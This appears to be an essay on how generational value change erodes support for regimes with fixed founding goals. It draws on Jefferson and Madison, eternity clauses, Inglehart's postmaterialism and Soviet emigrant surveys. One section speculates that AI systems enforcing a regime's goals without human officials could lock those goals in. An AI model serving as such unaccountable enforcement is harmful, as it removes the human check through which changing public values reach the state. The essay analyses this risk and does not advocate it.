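# Generational value change under regimes with fixed goals, and what automated enforcement would do to it

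## Fixed goals, new generations and the legitimacy gap

Some governments declare certain of their founding goals permanent, but every year some adults die and others come of age, and the newcomers may want something else. How long one generation's rules can rightly bind the next is an old question in political thought. In a letter to James Madison dated 6 September 1789, Thomas Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that every constitution should expire after 19 years.

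### Jefferson's calculation and Madison's reply

Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, started from a principle he took to be self-evident, that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that the living may use it and enjoy its fruits without owning it outright. On this view, the dead have no rights over anything. The historian Herbert Sloan points out in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living* (1993) that the premise was already a cliché, which natural-law writers had been repeating since at least the seventeenth century. Jefferson's arithmetic is more distinctive than the premise.

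Jefferson first imagined a society in which everyone is born on the same day, comes of age at 21 and dies 34 years later. At 21 such a generation could bind itself for 34 years, at 22 for 33, and at 54 for only one. In real populations people are born and die continuously, so he instead set the limit at the point when a majority of the adults who made an agreement have died. To calculate it, he used a table by the French naturalist Buffon of the ages at which 23,994 people had died, and supposed a society with 23,994 births a year whose members died at those ages. Its population would hold steady at 617,703, of whom 348,417 would be over 21. Half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, or 19 years to the nearest whole number.

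He concluded that no nation could validly take on a debt it would not repay within 19 years, and that every law and constitution lapses after the same period. Enforcing one for longer, he wrote, is "an act of force, and not of right". He anticipated the objection that laws need no expiry date because the living can always repeal those they dislike. He replied that a majority may be unable to repeal a law it opposes, because the people cannot assemble in person, their representation is unequal, factions capture the councils and bribes corrupt them. That majority would be better off if the law expired automatically.

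In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, his reply of 4 February 1790, Madison called the idea a great one but objected to most of it. He argued that a constitution that came up for renewal every 19 years would lose the reverence that comes with age and invite factions that might otherwise never form. A failed renewal could leave the country with no government. Debts often benefit later generations, as when their ancestors borrow to repel an invader, so those generations may fairly owe part of the bill. If ordinary laws lapsed, most property rights would lapse with them, and property would lose value as each deadline approached.

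Madison's alternative was tacit assent, by which people who grow up under a law count as having agreed to it "where no positive dissent appears". He doubted that any society could do without such a doctrine, because majority rule is itself a convention that newcomers never expressly agreed to. He admitted that the doctrine was dangerous, but hoped that well-designed institutions would contain the danger.

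Inferring assent from silence works only where people are free to dissent. If people can lose their jobs or go to prison for objecting, their silence is weak evidence of assent, because a frightened population looks much like a contented one. This problem affects nearly every attempt to find out what people under a repressive government think.

Later research informs the exchange but does not settle it. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that only half of national constitutions last more than nineteen years. The match with Jefferson's figure looks like a coincidence, since they explain how long constitutions last by social and political crises and constitutional design, not by how long voters live. Both men seem to have been right about reverence, but each about a different document. According to *Measuring and Manipulating Constitutional Evaluations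 in the States*, Americans think better of their state constitutions when they learn that these are regularly updated, but value the federal Constitution for its stability.

### Regimes with fixed goals

In his answer to the repeal objection, Jefferson assumes that a power of repeal exists, however clumsy, but some constitutions withhold it. A fixed-goal regime is a government or governing body that treats certain founding goals or rules as beyond revision. The clearest sign of one is a clause that forbids amending part of the constitution.

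Lawyers call constitutional provisions that forbid certain amendments eternity clauses. Iran's constitution has a broad one. Article 177 bars changes to a list of features, including the Islamic character of the political system, the official religion and the objectives of the Islamic Republic. Cuba's 2019 constitution makes the socialist system irrevocable and forbids any reform of that declaration. Democracies have such clauses too. Article 79(3) of the German Basic Law bars any amendment affecting the principles of Articles 1 and 20, which protect human dignity and the democratic order. Garlicki and Roznai note in *Introduction* (2019) that the German drafters wrote theirs with the failure of the Weimar Constitution in mind.

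The German case shows that people do not necessarily resent a rule they cannot revise. A rule that protects free elections still lets voters change nearly everything else. Trouble is more likely where the protected goal covers how people work, worship or dress, and where the same regime controls how they can object.

Constitutional provisions that are declared permanent are also weaker than they look. The constitutional scholar Yaniv Roznai explains in *Amending ‘Unamendable’ Provisions* that most clauses forbidding amendment can themselves be amended, so a legislature can amend the clause first and then change whatever it protected. Portugal did this in 1989, when legislators rewrote the list of unamendable principles in the 1976 constitution, which had included collective ownership of the means of production.

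Rulers can also change the policy without changing the text. In June 2026, as Alvarado reported in *Cuban Leader Asserts Commitment to Socialism Amid Economic Reforms* (2026), Cuba's National Assembly approved 176 economic measures. They allowed private financial institutions and private exchange houses, opened the non-state sector to foreign investment and removed general price caps. President Miguel Díaz-Canel told the same session twice that the country was not abandoning socialism. Whether that counts as keeping the goal is debatable. But people live under the policy, so a comparison between a regime's goals and its people's values has to cover the rules in force as well as the wording of the constitution.

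### Cohort replacement

A cohort is a set of people born in the same span of years. Cohort replacement is the change in a population's average views caused by older cohorts dying and younger ones reaching adulthood. A society outlives its members because new ones arrive every year, a turnover that the demographer Norman Ryder called "demographic metabolism" in *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (1985, first published in 1965). He argued that each new cohort may threaten stability but also gives the society an opportunity to transform itself.

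Suppose that 80% of the adults alive at a regime's founding support its central goal, that only 40% of each later cohort does, and that nobody ever changes their mind. By Jefferson's calculation, half the adults would be new after 19 years, so support would have fallen to 60%. It would reach 50% once three-quarters of the original adults were gone. No event would have caused the loss of the majority, and a survey that followed the same people over time would find no change in their views.

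In real populations, young and old can also differ for reasons unrelated to when they were born. Researchers separate three influences, which a 2015 Pew Research Center guide illustrates with familiar American examples.

An age effect comes from a person's stage of life. Young adults vote less than their elders, and Baby Boomers likewise took little part in politics when they were young but were among the most reliable voters from middle age on. A period effect comes from events that affect everyone at once. Trust in government, for example, dropped sharply across all generations in the 1970s, around the end of the Vietnam War and the Watergate affair. A cohort effect comes from the years in which a person grew up and stays with that person afterwards. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the effects of generation using age-period-cohort analysis* used a statistical model to estimate how marriage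 rates among Americans aged 23 to 38, drawn from four survey years between 1968 and 2019, would differ if only their generation varied. The model estimated that 38% would be married if all had been Millennials (born 1981 to 1996), and 68% if all had belonged to the generations born before 1946.

Separating the effects of age, period and generation is difficult because any two of them determine the third. Anyone who was 50 in 2016 was born around 1966, so collecting more data doesn't solve the problem. Statisticians can separate the effects only by adding assumptions, such as treating age as a smooth trend and generations as separate groups. The effort still matters. When Pew Research Center ran the same kind of model on how often young adults move house, an apparent difference between generations disappeared.

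If the young reject an official goal because they are young, the rulers of a fixed-goal regime can wait for them to settle down. If the cause is a cohort effect, waiting makes things worse, because each year some of the goal's supporters die and more people who reject it come of age. A period effect is the least predictable, because it can turn both older loyalists and the young against the goal, and it can also reverse.

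Adults do change their minds. Researchers call this intracohort change, to distinguish it from the replacement of older generations by younger ones. Among American Baby Boomers, support for legal marijuana fell from 47% in 1978 to 17% in 1990 and had climbed back to 50% by 2015, according to Pew Research Center. Support for same-sex marriage among all American adults rose from 36% to 55% between 2005 and 2015. Replacement explains part of that rise, but support grew in every generation, and ten years is too short for replacement alone to cause such a large change. Any forecast that a regime must lose public support as generations are replaced therefore needs evidence that the values in question last for life. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart claimed that the priorities people form while growing up do last.

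### What people value, whom they accept and what they obey

What people value, whether they think a regime has a right to rule, and whether they obey it can combine in almost any way, though discussions of unpopular regimes often confuse the three. A driver may think a town's speed limit absurd, accept the town's right to set it, and keep to it only where there is a camera. A devout believer may share every aim of a religious government and still deny that clerics should hold office. Someone who rejects both the aims and the rulers may obey every rule for life because the consequences of disobeying are too severe.

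Legitimacy is the belief among the governed that a regime has the right to rule, so researchers can, at least in principle, look for it with surveys. The "right" in Jefferson's letter is different, because a law loses it after 19 years whatever anyone thinks of the law.

The legitimacy gap is the distance between the goals a regime enforces and those the governed accept. Where data exist, the share of people who reject an enforced rule is a workable but rough measure of it. The gap can be wide even when almost everyone obeys. People can reject a rule and still accept the authority behind it, so a large majority against one rule does not show that they want the government gone. Where honest answers are risky, surveys probably understate the gap by an unknown amount.

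On this definition, the passage of time alone does not widen the gap. If each new cohort adopts the founders' goals, the gap can stay near zero for centuries, however many of Jefferson's 19-year periods pass. The gap widens when new cohorts want something else while the goals stay fixed, even though the government has done nothing new.

A legitimacy gap can lead to four outcomes. Rulers may revise the goals, as Portugal's did in 1989. The regime may fall. The gap may persist for a long time, with coercion securing obedience from people who don't believe in the goals. Or the regime may use schools, propaganda or control over who stays in the community to change people's values until they match the goals. One outcome can follow another. A gap that looked stable under coercion for forty years may still end in the regime's collapse, so how observers classify a case depends partly on when they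 look at it.

### Enforcement by machine

All of these outcomes have so far depended on large numbers of people who carry out orders. As police officers, judges, censors and teachers grow old and die, people from newer cohorts replace them. An official who no longer believes in a rule can apply it loosely, lose the paperwork, or refuse to enforce it in a crisis. A change in the population's values therefore spreads into the state, even if nobody amends the constitution.

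Automated enforcement could close that route. In automated enforcement, machines detect, decide on or punish rule-breaking, with few or no officials exercising judgment. A modest example is a roadside camera that reads a number plate and triggers a fine, though in most places an official will still hear an appeal. Other systems automate only detection. Software identifies a face or a message, and a police officer decides how to respond. The officer can still be lenient, but a superior with access to the same record can see it. In the most extreme case, which is hypothetical, AI systems would hold a regime's goals, interpret them in situations the founders never imagined, and apply penalties without any human official.

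Automated enforcement systems would not belong to a generation or retire, and unless someone changed them, they would have no successors with different views. Some researchers argue that AI could for this reason make lock-in feasible, meaning a state in which a goal or institution is very likely to last for a very long time. Whether automated enforcement would keep a regime fixed while its society changes, and what would follow if it did, depends in large part on how such regimes have ended in the past. If they fell mainly because their own officials stopped carrying out orders, replacing those officials would remove the usual cause of collapse. If they fell because the rulers themselves lost faith in the goals, or because the money ran out, automated enforcement would change much less.

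## How values change between generations: Inglehart's theory and its critics

West Europeans who came of age in the late 1960s wanted different things from politics than their parents did. Inglehart's *The Silent Revolution in Europe* (1971) traced the difference to the conditions in which each cohort grew up, and argued that it would probably last as the young grew older. If people instead revise their priorities throughout life, a legitimacy gap can open or close within a few years.

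### Scarcity and socialization

Inglehart's theory combines two hypotheses. The first, the scarcity hypothesis, is that people give most weight to their unmet needs. His example was a man lost in a desert, who thinks only about water until he finds some, then about food, and later perhaps about building a reserve. Nearly everyone wants freedom and respect, but people who are hungry or frightened attend to food and safety first.

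Under the socialization hypothesis, people form their basic values before adulthood and change them little afterwards. Inglehart's example is a miser who grew up poor and keeps hoarding long after he has enough.

Together the hypotheses imply a long delay between prosperity and value change. Inglehart (2008), in *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006*, estimated that cohorts raised in prosperity begin to enter the electorate 15 or 20 years after it starts and need decades more to become a majority. The change depends on how secure people feel, so the welfare state matters as well as income. There should be no generation gap where children grow up no more secure than their parents did. Inglehart reported that young and old hold about equally traditional values in low-income countries that had seen little growth for fifty years.

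People who grow up under a government that delivers order and prosperity therefore take both for granted. Inglehart expected them to defer less to authority and to put self-expression and participation ahead of economic and physical security. He later called these priorities postmaterialist. Such people would not necessarily bring down a regime.

### The survey question and the 1970 results

Inglehart measured these priorities by asking people to choose the two most desirable of four national goals. Those who chose "maintaining order in the nation" and "fighting rising prices" counted as materialists. Those who chose "protecting freedom of speech" and giving people more say in important political decisions counted as postmaterialists. Those who chose one goal from each pair counted as mixed. Researchers usually summarise the answers in an index, the percentage of postmaterialists minus the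 percentage of materialists, which runs from −100 to 100.

Inglehart made respondents choose among the four goals because most people favour all of them. Someone classed as a materialist may strongly favour free speech but think that prices matter more this year. The index therefore measures priorities and cannot show how many people reject a government's goals, so it is only indirect evidence about a legitimacy gap.

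In February and March 1970, polling firms put the question to about 10,000 people in Britain, West Germany, France, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. Materialists outnumbered postmaterialists in every country, by 43% to 10% in West Germany and by 30% to 17% in the Netherlands, where the gap was smallest. About half of each sample gave mixed answers or none.

Values differed much more by age than by country. Materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by more than twelve to one among people aged 65 and over, but postmaterialists were slightly ahead among those born after the Second World War.

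A single survey could not show whether this was an age effect, which would fade as the young grew older, or a cohort effect. Inglehart acknowledged in 1971 that a conclusive test would take several decades of surveys.

### The arithmetic of replacement

A population's average view is the sum, over all cohorts, of each cohort's share of the population multiplied by that cohort's view:

average = Σ (share × view)

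The average can therefore change because the shares change or because the views change. Over any period, the two parts add up exactly:

change in average = Σ (change in share × mean view) + Σ (mean share × change in view)

"Mean" here is the midpoint between a cohort's figures at the start and at the end. The first sum is replacement and the second is intracohort change. (A cohort that is missing at one end has no view there, so researchers need a convention, such as using the view it held when it entered.)

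Suppose a country has 60 adult cohorts of equal size, and 80% of each cohort supports a founding rule. Each year the oldest cohort dies and a new one comes of age, in which only 30% support the rule. Nobody changes their mind. Each year the new cohort replaces a sixtieth of the adults, and its support is 50 points lower, so national support falls by 50/60, or about 0.8 points. After 36 years, 36 cohorts have 30% support and 24 have 80%, so national support is 50%. After 60 years the last founding cohort has died, and national support stops falling at 30%.

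The speed of change depends on how much the newcomers differ from the people they replace. If 70% of each new cohort supported the rule, support would fall by less than 0.2 percentage points a year, and a majority would always support it.

Intracohort change can easily outpace a process this slow. In the first example, support stands at 60% after 24 years. A scandal that took ten points off every cohort would bring it to 50% at once, rather than twelve years later. Intracohort change could also help the rulers, who could cancel the first year's loss by winning over one adult in 120.

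### Western Europe after 1970

In Inglehart's data, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by about four to one across the six countries in the early 1970s, but by 2006 postmaterialists were slightly ahead. In the United States, materialists went from outnumbering postmaterialists three to one to being outnumbered two to one. Cohorts did not turn materialist as they aged, and most ended the period slightly more postmaterialist than they began it. Recessions and inflation pushed every cohort towards materialism, but only for a few years.

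The shift toward postmaterialism was also nearing its end, since Europeans born after about 1965 were no more postmaterialist than those born in the two decades after the war. Inglehart attributed this to youth unemployment, welfare cuts and rising inequality, which had stopped each new cohort from growing up more secure than the last. He expected generational replacement to have no further effect on the index once the pre-war cohorts had died, unless security began to rise again.

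In *Postmaterialist Values and Adult Political Learning*, the political scientist Raül Tormos (2012) disputed how much of the shift came from generational replacement. He used a method that Inglehart had developed with Paul Abramson, which keeps the mix of cohorts as it was in 1970, as if nobody died or came of age, and applies each cohort's later views to that fixed population. Any rise in its average must come from people changing their minds. Abramson and Inglehart found no such rise between 1970 and 1984, so they attributed the shift to replacement. Tormos extended the series to 1999 and fitted straight lines to the results for the real and fixed populations. The line for the real population rose by 26.8 points, and the lines for the fixed populations rose by 16.9 to 20.5 points, depending on how he treated the dwindling oldest cohorts. He therefore attributed 63% to 76% of the total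 rise to change within cohorts, and suggested that growing prosperity had changed adults of all ages.

However, the straight lines leave out much of the detail. The observed index rose by only about 15 points, from −27.6 to −12.3. The cohort figures Tormos reported show where that rise came from.

| Years of birth | Share of sample, 1970 | Index, 1970 | Share of sample, 1999 | Index, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
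| Up to 1905 | 17% | −52 | under 1% | – |
| 1906–1915 | 15% | −44 | 1% | −26 |
| 1916–1925 | 14% | −31 | 6% | −38 |
| 1926–1935 | 18% | −28 | 13% | −31 |
| 1936–1945 | 18% | −19 | 14% | −13 |
| 1946–1954 | 18% | 4 | 14% | −12 |
| 1955–1964 | – | – | 17% | −8 |
| 1965–1974 | – | – | 20% | −5 |
| 1975 onwards | – | – | 15% | 1 |

The national average for each year is the average of the cohorts' scores, weighted by their shares. Between 1970 and 1999, three of the four cohorts born from 1916 to 1954 became more materialist. Weighted by their size in 1970, the four averaged −18 in 1970 and −23 in 1999. Nearly all of the observed rise therefore came from replacement, as very materialist cohorts died and less materialist ones took their place.

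The choice of dates matters a great deal, because the same four cohorts averaged −37 in 1981 and −9 in 1989. Most of the national rise between those years came from people changing their minds. These swings fit Inglehart's account, in which period effects cancel out over time, better than they fit a steady intracohort trend. But they were also very large, with the cohort born between 1946 and 1954 going from 4 in 1970 to −28 in 1980 and back to 3 in 1989. A swing of that size would matter far more to rulers in a crisis than ten years of cohort replacement.

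Some of the swing may come from the question itself. People are more likely to choose "fighting rising prices" when prices are rising, whatever their deeper values. Tormos noted that critics had made an unrefuted case against treating the index as a measure of fundamental values. Inglehart's series also changes surveys. His figures up to 1997 come from the Eurobarometer, a regular survey that the European Union sponsors, and his later ones come mainly from the World Values Survey, which researchers have run in waves since 1981. The Eurobarometer still showed materialists 12 points ahead in 1999, so the switch may account for part of the final rise.

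### Age, period, cohort and the same people twice

The roughly level lines of Inglehart's cohorts do not quite prove, as he thought, that ageing has no effect on these values. Suppose surveys show that each cohort's views stay the same for life, and that each cohort is one point more permissive than the one born a year earlier. A pure cohort effect would produce this pattern. The same pattern would appear with no cohort effect at all if people lost one point of permissiveness with each year of age while changes in society added one point to everyone each year. The two explanations predict identical figures in every survey but lead to different forecasts. If the changes in society stopped, people would become less permissive as they aged under the second explanation, but not under the first.

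This problem affects any attempt to separate age, period and cohort effects, because an analyst can add any number to the yearly age and cohort effects, subtract it from the yearly period effect, and get exactly the same predictions. She therefore needs outside knowledge to choose between explanations. Here, the absence of an age gap in poor, stagnant countries counts against an ageing effect, since people there grow old too. It would also be a strange coincidence if ageing and period effects had cancelled each other out for 35 years.

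Panel surveys, which interview the same people repeatedly, do not remove this ambiguity, but they show whether people who change their minds keep their new views. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey 2020) uses American panels from 2006 to 2014, which interviewed each person three times over about four years. Someone who gives a new answer at the second interview because she has changed her mind will probably repeat it at the third. If the new answer was a slip or a passing mood, her third answer is as likely to match the first as the second.

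One of the questions was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes had been temporary, about 129 of those people would have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. That suggests only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, changed their minds for good.

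Of 183 questions on attitudes and behaviour, 75 showed no lasting change. On most questions, less than 1% of the sample showed lasting change, and on none did more than 5%. Where lasting change did differ by age, it was usually more common among younger adults. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) reanalysed the same questions with a different statistical model, treating each panel separately. A model of fixed views with temporary fluctuations fitted best in 71% of the 536 resulting datasets, and a model of lasting change fitted best in 16%. Only the questions about reading a newspaper, keeping a gun at home and going to bars showed evidence of lasting change in all three panels.

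These results support the socialization hypothesis, but a four-year window is short. If 1% of people permanently changed sides every two years, all in the same direction, opinion would shift by 15 percentage points in thirty years. Kiley and Vaisey's method also ignores any shift that moves everyone equally in one direction, so it could miss a period effect that turned a whole population against a rule. In their later article, they added that views that look settled in ordinary years may still undergo lasting change after major public events.

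Longer panels do find more change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, followed 428 measures through six long-running panels in five countries and found lasting change well into adulthood. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, a later analysis of 610 questions from seven surveys in five countries, largely reconciles the two results by examining how much people change as well as whether they do. It found that change within individuals was common but explained only a small share of the lasting differences in people's answers. In most cases, then, adults' starting views are a better guide to what they think now than how they have changed since.

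### Brym's objection: China, Russia and the United States

Inglehart's European evidence came from countries that had grown rich and stayed at peace. In *After Postmaterialism*, the sociologist Robert Brym (2016) compared World Values Survey results for three great powers from the 1989–1993 and 2010–2014 waves. The share of postmaterialists fell by more than eight points in the United States, to 17%, and by more than ten points in China, to 3%, even though China's economy grew faster than almost any in history. In Russia the share stayed at about 2%, among the lowest in the world. Brym concluded that the theory neglects rising inequality and rivalry between great powers, two causes of insecurity that can outweigh economic growth.

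Inglehart (2016) replied in a comment, also titled *After Postmaterialism*, that he had never predicted a rise in postmaterialist values regardless of conditions, and that his theory predicts a reversal when security falls. He also corrected Brym's claim that Russian income per head rose by 999% between 1999 and 2013. In constant dollars it nearly doubled, from $3,504 to $6,922, and in 2015 it was only about 10% above its 1989 level. Between 1989 and 2015, Russians had also lived through the collapse of the Soviet state, rising crime and falling male life expectancy.

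Inglehart explained China's case by the delay between economic growth and value change. Most Chinese adults had grown up close to subsistence, and at least 30 million people had starved after the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt at rapid industrialisation. Inglehart argued that recent growth could not change what these adults had learned as children. He conceded that postmaterialism had declined somewhat in the United States, and agreed with Brym that the reasons were stagnant incomes for most people and the country's less secure position in the world. He thought these reasons were consistent with his theory.

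The reply works well for Russia. For China, it explains why postmaterialism had not risen, but not why it fell so fast. According to Brym, the steepest Chinese decline came in the early 1990s. New cohorts replace only about a twelfth of the adult population in five years. Even if none of the newcomers had been postmaterialists, replacement could have lowered the share, which started a little above 13%, by only about one percentage point. If the early and later samples were comparable, many Chinese adults must have changed their answers, and the share had not recovered some twenty years later, although period effects are supposed to fade in Inglehart's theory.

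His defence also makes the theory harder to test. If security is a feeling that depends on inequality, crime and foreign threats as well as income, and its effects take decades to appear, almost any short-term result is compatible with the theory. A fair test would compare Chinese people who grew up during the boom with their elders. A 2006 survey of 10,151 people allows a partial comparison, although its three questions, on foreign culture, democracy and obedience to the government, are crude. Brym reported that younger people scored higher on self-expression, as the theory implies, and that Communist Party members scored higher than non-members. But people in rich provinces scored no higher than people in poor ones, and household income made no difference. Inglehart objected that the three questions might measure passing attitudes rather than basic values.

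Later work has not settled the matter. Zhang and Brym suggested that those who gain most from China's growth may lean towards traditional values, while those who feel threatened by inequality become more liberal. Chen (2021), in *Is a silent revolution in the making in China*, wrote that some scholars see Inglehart's shift already under way, while others think growth has instead increased support for the government.

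### Values moving apart

National averages moved apart on 27 of 40 questions about values between 1981 and 2022, among 76 countries with at least two waves of the World Values Survey. If rising security pushed every society in the same direction, countries should have become more alike as the world grew richer. The gaps widened most on personal freedom and obedience, and the spread between countries more than doubled on whether homosexuality is justifiable. Most of this divergence happened in the earlier waves, with little further widening in the later ones. Neighbouring countries, meanwhile, have grown more similar to each other.

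Some countries moved in opposite directions. The share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% in Australia's first survey to 18% in the latest wave. In Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%. Others moved in the same direction at different speeds. Income per head roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to about $50,000. Acceptance of homosexuality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong.

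*Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart*, a researcher's summary of recent work, argues that wealth has such different effects because money and technology give people more choice, which they use according to values they already hold. The evidence comes from China, where rice farming in the south traditionally demanded more cooperation than wheat farming in the north. The researcher's team used census data on divorce, living alone and living with extended family to build an index of how collectivist each province is. The link between rice farming and collectivism was not statistically significant in 1990. By 2020 it was stronger and significant, even though far fewer people worked on farms. Since the two regions share a government, rivalry between states cannot easily explain why they diverged. But the index measures how people live, which depends on housing and migration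 as well as on values.

There is also evidence of a common trend. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, a 2025 study of 25,422 people in 90 societies, found that norms about which behaviours are appropriate in everyday situations had loosened. This finding is compatible with divergence on deeper values, because people can grow more relaxed about how others behave in public while continuing to disagree about divorce, obedience or religion.

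Cohort replacement moves a society towards whatever its newest members believe, which may be more religious, more nationalist or more deferential than what their grandparents believed. The legitimacy gap could therefore narrow with each new cohort under a regime founded on obedience and tradition, and widen under one founded on secular equality.

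## The Soviet Union: official doctrine and the last Soviet generation

Soviet leaders counted on the young to carry communism forward. Schools taught the doctrine, and the Komsomol, the Communist Party's youth league, enrolled a growing share of teenagers. Soviet sociologists wrote that activism learned in youth usually lasts a lifetime. Some Western scholars also expected this to work. The political scientist Merle Fainsod thought that each new generation gave the rulers a fresh chance to rebuild their support. Two large surveys of emigrants, taken about thirty years apart, suggest that earlier cohorts of young people supported the system but later ones did not.

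### Two surveys, thirty years apart

In the early 1950s, Harvard researchers questioned almost 3,000 former Soviet citizens in Europe. Most were Russians and Ukrainians who had ended up in camps for displaced persons after the Second World War and had chosen not to go home. The young and well educated were the least hostile to the Soviet system. They tended to approve of its welfare programmes, and most of those born after the revolution said they had not wanted to leave the country in 1940. Older and less educated people were more likely to prefer the old Russia and to want nothing of the Soviet system kept.

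From March 1983 to January 1984, staff of the Soviet Interview Project interviewed a later wave of emigrants, 2,793 adults who had arrived in the United States since 1979. Each interview lasted about three hours and covered the person's "last normal period", the five years before plans to emigrate disrupted their life. For most, that period ended between 1978 and 1981.

This time the young and the educated were more critical. In *Politics, Work and Daily Life in the USSR*, the project's director, Millar (1984), called this reversal perhaps the project's most significant surprise. On a scale from 1 (very satisfied) to 4 (very dissatisfied), people under 31 rated the supply of consumer goods 3.44 on average, and people over 54 rated it 2.99. University graduates rated their standard of living 2.55, compared with 2.23 among people with four to six years of schooling.

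The young and educated said they had received more than their share of the country's material benefits, so poverty does not explain these complaints. Wealth itself does not explain them either, because the richest quarter of households were more satisfied with their standard of living than the poorest quarter (average ratings of 2.25 and 2.64, where lower means more satisfied), while educated people were less satisfied despite their advantages.

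A cohort effect fits the two surveys better than a simple age effect. People born between 1916 and 1925, who were among the young in the Harvard study, were still among the strongest supporters of state control of the economy in 1983. A simple age effect cannot explain both surveys, because if young people always rebelled and then settled down, the young would have been the critics in both. Instead, they were the most favourable group in the first and the least favourable in the second.

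In her chapter of the volume, the political scientist Donna Bahry argued that the young judged the system by its current performance in both the 1930s and the 1970s. The young of the 1930s saw rapid promotion for people with some schooling, while those of the 1970s saw a slowing economy and visible privilege. More than half of the people born after 1940 thought that inequality had peaked under Leonid Brezhnev, who led the country from 1964 to 1982, compared with a third of the oldest groups. Older people remembered terror and hunger, so they gave the government credit for ending them. As these older people died, the regime lost a source of support that it could not replace.

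### What emigrants can and cannot show

People who leave a country are a poor sample of those who stay. More than 90% of the people in the second survey were Jewish or had a Jewish spouse, and most were highly educated and came from big cities. The researchers therefore warned against applying the survey's percentages to the Soviet population as a whole. They used the survey to compare groups within the sample, such as old and young or more and less educated people.

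Some totals are still useful as limits. Fewer than 30% of the emigrants had read samizdat, illegal literature that was copied and passed around, and the share among Soviet citizens who stayed was probably lower. The emigrants were also less hostile than one might expect. Asked why they had left, 48% mentioned family or friends, 46% religion or ethnicity, and 43% politics (they could give several reasons). Jewish and non-Jewish emigrants gave similar answers about private farming and public medical care, but not about nationality.

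A more serious problem for comparing generations is that old and young often left for different reasons. Among people born between 1951 and 1955, 54% gave a political reason, compared with 16% of those born between 1905 and 1910, who had mostly followed their families. Some of the apparent generation gap may therefore reflect the difference between people who chose to leave and people who went along with them. Bahry's analysis of political behaviour controlled for each person's part in the decision. Even then, university-educated people born after 1940 were more likely than others to have joined unofficial study groups, protests or similar activities. Forty years after Stalin's purges, people who had come of age during them were the least likely to have taken part.

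The evidence for a generation gap around 1980 is stronger than the evidence that the gap had earlier been reversed, because the reversal is inferred from two surveys whose samples differ in almost every respect. One was half rural and largely Slavic, while the other was urban and largely Jewish.

### What the critics would have kept

The emigrants rejected some Soviet rules almost unanimously and supported others by a wide margin. In another chapter, the political scientist Brian Silver reported their views on six features of the system. Each question set the Soviet practice against an alternative, such as state ownership of all heavy industry against private ownership of all of it, and people placed themselves on a seven-point scale between the two. In the table, the three points on the Soviet side of the middle count as acceptance and the three on the other side as rejection.

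| Soviet practice | Accepted | Middle | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free medical care from the state | 66% | 19% | 15% |
| State ownership of heavy industry | 49% | 18% | 33% |
| Society's rights placed above those of the accused | 29% | 27% | 44% |
| No right to strike | 19% | 16% | 65% |
| State control of agriculture | 13% | 11% | 76% |
| Permits to live in large cities | 11% | 5% | 84% |

By this measure, the legitimacy gap among the emigrants ranged from 15% to 84% across the six rules. An average would obscure the fact that a government could have met many of the objections without giving up public medicine or state-owned steelworks. Even among those who said they would keep nothing of the Soviet system, 31% gave free medical care the strongest possible endorsement. The Harvard project's respondents had also named education and health care as the features most worth keeping.

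Silver found that within every birth cohort, support for these practices fell with each step up in education. After he controlled for education and material satisfaction, the cohorts no longer differed significantly in their support for state control of the economy. The youngest cohort still gave more weight to individual rights. Much of the apparent generation gap on the economy may therefore have come from the spread of schooling, which the regime had promoted.

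But schooling does not always produce critics. In the Harvard study, educated people were more loyal, perhaps because a diploma raised a person's status much more then than it did later. Education may raise people's expectations, and its effect on loyalty may depend on whether the system can meet those expectations.

### Official language as ritual

The most active members of official organisations often came from the same cohorts as the rule-breakers. Nearly three-quarters of the emigrants born after 1925 had joined the Komsomol, a far higher share than among older emigrants. The younger group was also about twice as likely to have taken part in unofficial political activities. Judging by membership alone, the regime would have concluded that it was winning over the young.

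In *Everything was forever, until it was no more*, the anthropologist Alexei Yurchak tries to explain how people could take part so fully and care so little. He argues that between the 1950s and the 1980s, official language became so standardised that repeating it in the correct form mattered more than what it meant. A student might vote for a Komsomol resolution without listening to it, because the vote ended the meeting and left the evening free for friends or music. She would not be lying, because neither she nor the person counting hands would treat the vote as a statement of her beliefs.

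Yurchak calls this way of living *vnye*, Russian for "outside". People stayed in the system and used its jobs and clubs, but filled their lives with interests that official doctrine did not describe. They regarded themselves as normal and found both party activists and dissidents strange. Because hardly anyone took the slogans literally, few bothered to refute them. The system seemed permanent because everyone heard everyone else repeat the slogans, yet few people were surprised when it collapsed.

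Platt and Nathans (2011), in *Socialist in Form, Indeterminate in Content*, trace the attitude back to the 1960s through Natalia Baranskaya's story "A Week Like Any Other". Its heroine, Olga, is a laboratory worker with two children who receives an official questionnaire about childbearing. When her colleagues argue about whether women should have babies for the country's sake, she says she had hers "purely out of considerations of state" and challenges the others to beat her output. The joke neither attacks nor defends the state's aims. But Olga is tired and anxious, and Platt and Nathans think the comfortable detachment Yurchak describes developed only later, as people grew used to the distance between official language and private life.

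Yurchak's critics have mostly disputed what his account explains. Reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, the historian Sheila Fitzpatrick read him as claiming that people did at some level believe in socialism, and that the system collapsed because its language had changed. Yurchak replied that he had set out to explain why nobody expected the collapse, not what caused it. Platt and Nathans answer that explaining what made the collapse possible is already part of explaining its causes. They connect the detachment Yurchak describes with absenteeism, drinking at work and a general lack of interest in repairing the economy. Their argument seems right, because a planned economy needs people to take its plans seriously, and indifference could weaken it even without protest.

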